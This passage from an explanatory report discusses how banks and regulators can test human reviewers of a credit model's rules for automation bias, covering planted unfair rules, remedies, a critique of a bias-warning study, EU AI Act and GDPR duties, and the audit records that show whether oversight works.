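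The two weaker results need different remedies. Reviewer 2 may need less paperwork, or a manager who doesn't mind objections. Training in how to recognise unfair rules would probably do little for Reviewer 2. It might help Reviewer 3, and so might figures on how many people in each group a rule covers.

The bank would misjudge the reviewers if it went by the number of correct judgements. Reviewer 2 has the highest score, and someone who approved all 100 rules without reading them would score 90, which is better than Reviewer 1.

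These figures are also imprecise, because only 10 rules are unfair. Each reviewer's sensitivity has a standard error of about 0.5, so even the difference between Reviewers 1 and 3 could be due to chance. A bank needs more unfair rules or several reviews to compare individual reviewers, but fewer to judge a panel as a whole.

### Planting unfair rules

In a real review nobody knows in advance which rules are unfair, so the bank can't calculate any of this unless it adds some rules whose status it does know:

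1. Someone outside the review writes 10 or more unfair rules that look like the model's own, and a similar number of harmless ones.
2. That person checks against the records that each unfair rule falls mainly on one group and does not help to predict default. The harmless rules should predict default and affect the groups about equally.
3. The practitioner mixes them with the real rules. The reviewers know that the list may contain planted rules, but not how many or which.
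4. After the review, the practitioner counts how many planted rules of each kind each reviewer flagged.
5. The practitioner takes all the planted rules out, and a second person confirms this before the model goes into use.

Most of the unfair rules used to test reviewers should discriminate through proxies. Almost any reviewer would object to a rule that refuses women, so a high score on a test made of such rules would be weak evidence of careful review. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate also depended heavily on the kind of error.

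The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many unfair rules remain in the model. Suppose the reviewers catch 6 of 10 planted rules and also find 12 real unfair rules. If the real ones are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the model had about 12/0.6, or 20, unfair rules, and the reviewers missed about eight. With only 10 planted rules, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 38.

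Planted rules are most useful when a review finds nothing. If the reviewers approve all the real rules but catch eight of 10 planted proxies, the bank has some reason to believe that its model contains few such proxies. If they catch none, their approval is very weak evidence of that, because a panel that normally caught even 30% of unfair rules would miss all 10 only about 3% of the time.

The bank can test for selective acceptance in the same way. It could write two versions of a planted rule, one that harms young applicants and one that harms older applicants to the same degree, and show each version to half of the reviewers. If, across several such pairs, reviewers much more often catch the rules that harm one group, they probably find unfairness to the other group easier to accept.

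The evidence for planting faults is thin. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for organisations to test their staff periodically or run "reliance drills" to detect too much trust in AI. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading manipulated items through a task to see whether people notice them. Neither group reports a trial in a review of rules. Planting faults is a reasonable way to measure a review, but it is unclear whether it also makes reviewers more careful. Reviewers who expect planted faults may look harder than usual, so the test could overstate how well they do when they expect none.

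### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence is for having reviewers judge before they see the model's answer. The experiments on legal cases and trainee teachers support this. The third apartment experiment also suggests that it helps people notice a readable model's mistakes, although people were not randomly assigned to judge first or second.

In a trial run for that experiment, people estimated each apartment's price just before they saw the model's price for it. Those with the simplest formula soon began to give first estimates close to the model's, probably because they had learned to apply the formula themselves. Reviewers should therefore rate all of the rules before they see any of the model's answers.

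Requiring written reasons could make a review worse if the requirement applies only to objections. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, even a small typing requirement reduced the number of objections. They ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to document each rejection of an AI's recommendation, which nobody in their study had to do. A bank can avoid most of the problem by asking for a short reason whether the reviewer keeps a rule or objects to it. Beck and colleagues instead suggest splitting the work, so that one group judges what is wrong and another corrects it.

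The evidence on giving people more time is mixed. In the same experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign anyone to work slowly, so the slower participants may have been more conscientious. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when short of time.

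How reviewers use their time may matter more. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The equivalent in a review of rules would be to read them all quickly, then spend most of the time on those that affect one group much more than another.

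Paying for accuracy had no measurable effect in the emissions experiment, but the bonus was only £0.75 and only the top tenth could win it. Choosing sceptical reviewers looks more promising. People with a negative view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. However, attitude data were available for less than half of the participants. Attitudes towards AI also don't measure attitudes towards women or migrants, so a sceptic may catch a model's mistakes in general and still share its biases.

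### Warnings that the model may be biased

Another possible remedy is to show people how biased a model is while they use it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans who had no expertise in the field. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were adapted from the Florida criminal records. They did this alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with both the recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants.

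The study used no real AI. The researchers made the recommendations right half the time for every group and generated the charts randomly, so a participant could not have learned from a chart which recommendations to distrust.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, and between decisions about men and women. They report that these gaps fell significantly. However, participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition, and an unbiased person will, on average, have a larger gap by chance when they make fewer decisions. The last row of the table shows the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

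| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Reported gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Reported gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce almost exactly this pattern, so the study gives no good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Daish and colleagues say they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers beforehand and found it was not significant, but the calculation above suggests it was large enough to explain the whole result. They could have avoided the problem by giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

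They also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, but this figure has a similar weakness. People who worked alone were right about 4.8 times out of 8, and half of the candidates had reoffended, so correct denials must have outnumbered wrong ones overall. The average per person can be 45% only if people who rarely or never denied parole lowered it. This is less of a problem when each person makes more decisions.

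The study bears on automation bias because participants gave some weight to worthless recommendations, and the warnings did not clearly change that. Since the recommendations were balanced, people who ignored them would have agreed with them 50% of the time. Participants agreed 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not significant. At the 58.9% rate, a recommendation to deny parole made denial about 18 percentage points more likely than a recommendation to grant it did.

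A warning based on a real measurement might work better, since people could use it to decide when to disagree. The recruiters and bankers in the Commission's experiment had an accurate warning, but it was general and made no measurable difference to them. For now, an organisation that finds that a model is biased should change the model rather than rely on a warning to make up for the bias.

### What EU law asks for

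Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about welfare. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

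Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, examine how far these duties promote fairness. They conclude that overseers are also meant to counteract bias, because non-discrimination is one of the fundamental rights that Article 14 aims to protect. They find that the Act supports this only in part. The weaknesses they list include how it divides duties between developers and users, its lack of rules for the organisation as a whole, and the risk that explanations of a system will increase people's reliance on it.

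Article 14 sets no minimum for how many faults overseers must catch, so a bank could train its staff about automation bias without finding out whether they still have it. The article also concerns systems in use, so a review of rules before deployment is closer to Article 10, which requires developers to examine their training data for bias and take steps to correct it.

To do this, they often need data that privacy law restricts. Article 10(5) allows, but does not require, developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so a bank doesn't need this exception to compare its decisions for men and women.

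Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to uses such as credit and recruitment from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and widening the permission to use sensitive data. An organisation should check the current timetable and wording before relying on either version.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then the person can usually demand that a human intervene.

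A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision, depending on how much the score influences the outcome. A record of how often staff depart from a score, and in which cases, would be useful evidence of that influence.

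### Does a duty of oversight legitimise bad models?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to such duties in a 2022 article on governments' use of algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to use and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto frontline staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public review both before going ahead.

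Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on a system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it. They argue that oversight still seems preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also give two reasons for oversight that don't depend on catching errors. A person can be legally responsible for a decision, while an AI system can't, and a person can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances.

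The argument from responsibility is weak when overseers have little chance of noticing a fault. Holding a loan officer responsible for a pattern visible only across thousands of decisions would be unfair, and would take pressure off the bank that chose the model. The argument from empathy is better, but it supports giving staff discretion in unusual cases more than having them approve every output.

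A stronger reply is that oversight sometimes works. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County made decisions with a much smaller racial gap than their tool would have produced alone, so Green's conclusion is too pessimistic as a general claim about what people can do. But Kentucky's judges had the same formal power over their tool, and the racial gap there grew. The law treats both cases as human oversight, so Green is right that an agency should have to show that its own oversight works. For a review of rules, planting faults is one way to test this.

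### The records an outside judge should ask for

A regulator, court or auditor who examines a review afterwards has to rely on the records the organisation kept. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. These conditions also apply to reviewers, and the records contain some evidence of most of them.

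| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The rules exactly as reviewers saw them, with any highlights or recommendations | Advice that could have influenced the reviewers, or missing figures on whom each rule affects |
| Each reviewer's first ratings, with times | Ratings entered after a discussion, or too quickly for the reviewer to have read the rules |
| Reasons for keeping rules as well as for objecting | The same phrase repeated for every rule |
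| Results on planted rules, by reviewer and by type | Low catch rates, especially for proxies |
| Every objection and the response to it | Objections that changed nothing, with no explanation |
| The reviewers' employers, qualifications and earlier edits to the model | People who are checking their own work or depend on whoever wants the model approved |
| Measurements by group for every version, including abandoned ones | Edits that made no difference, or a final version chosen for one lucky result |

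The time reviewers spend on each rule is one of the easier things to check. The clinicians who rated the intensive-care rules took about 20 seconds for each, and judging whether a rule is a proxy should take longer, so an average of three seconds would be hard to defend. A long average proves little about how carefully someone reviewed the rules, since they may have left the screen open while doing something else.

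The record of objections matters most where reviewers lack power. Amsterdam's Participation Council clearly understood its objection to the welfare model and was motivated to press it, but it could not stop the pilot. Anyone judging the review only by the quality of the council's comments would have thought it was real.

An organisation can also write these records after the review, or choose planted rules that its reviewers are sure to catch. A regulator that can step in before the review begins should therefore write some of the planted rules itself and keep the list to itself until the reviewers have submitted their ratings.
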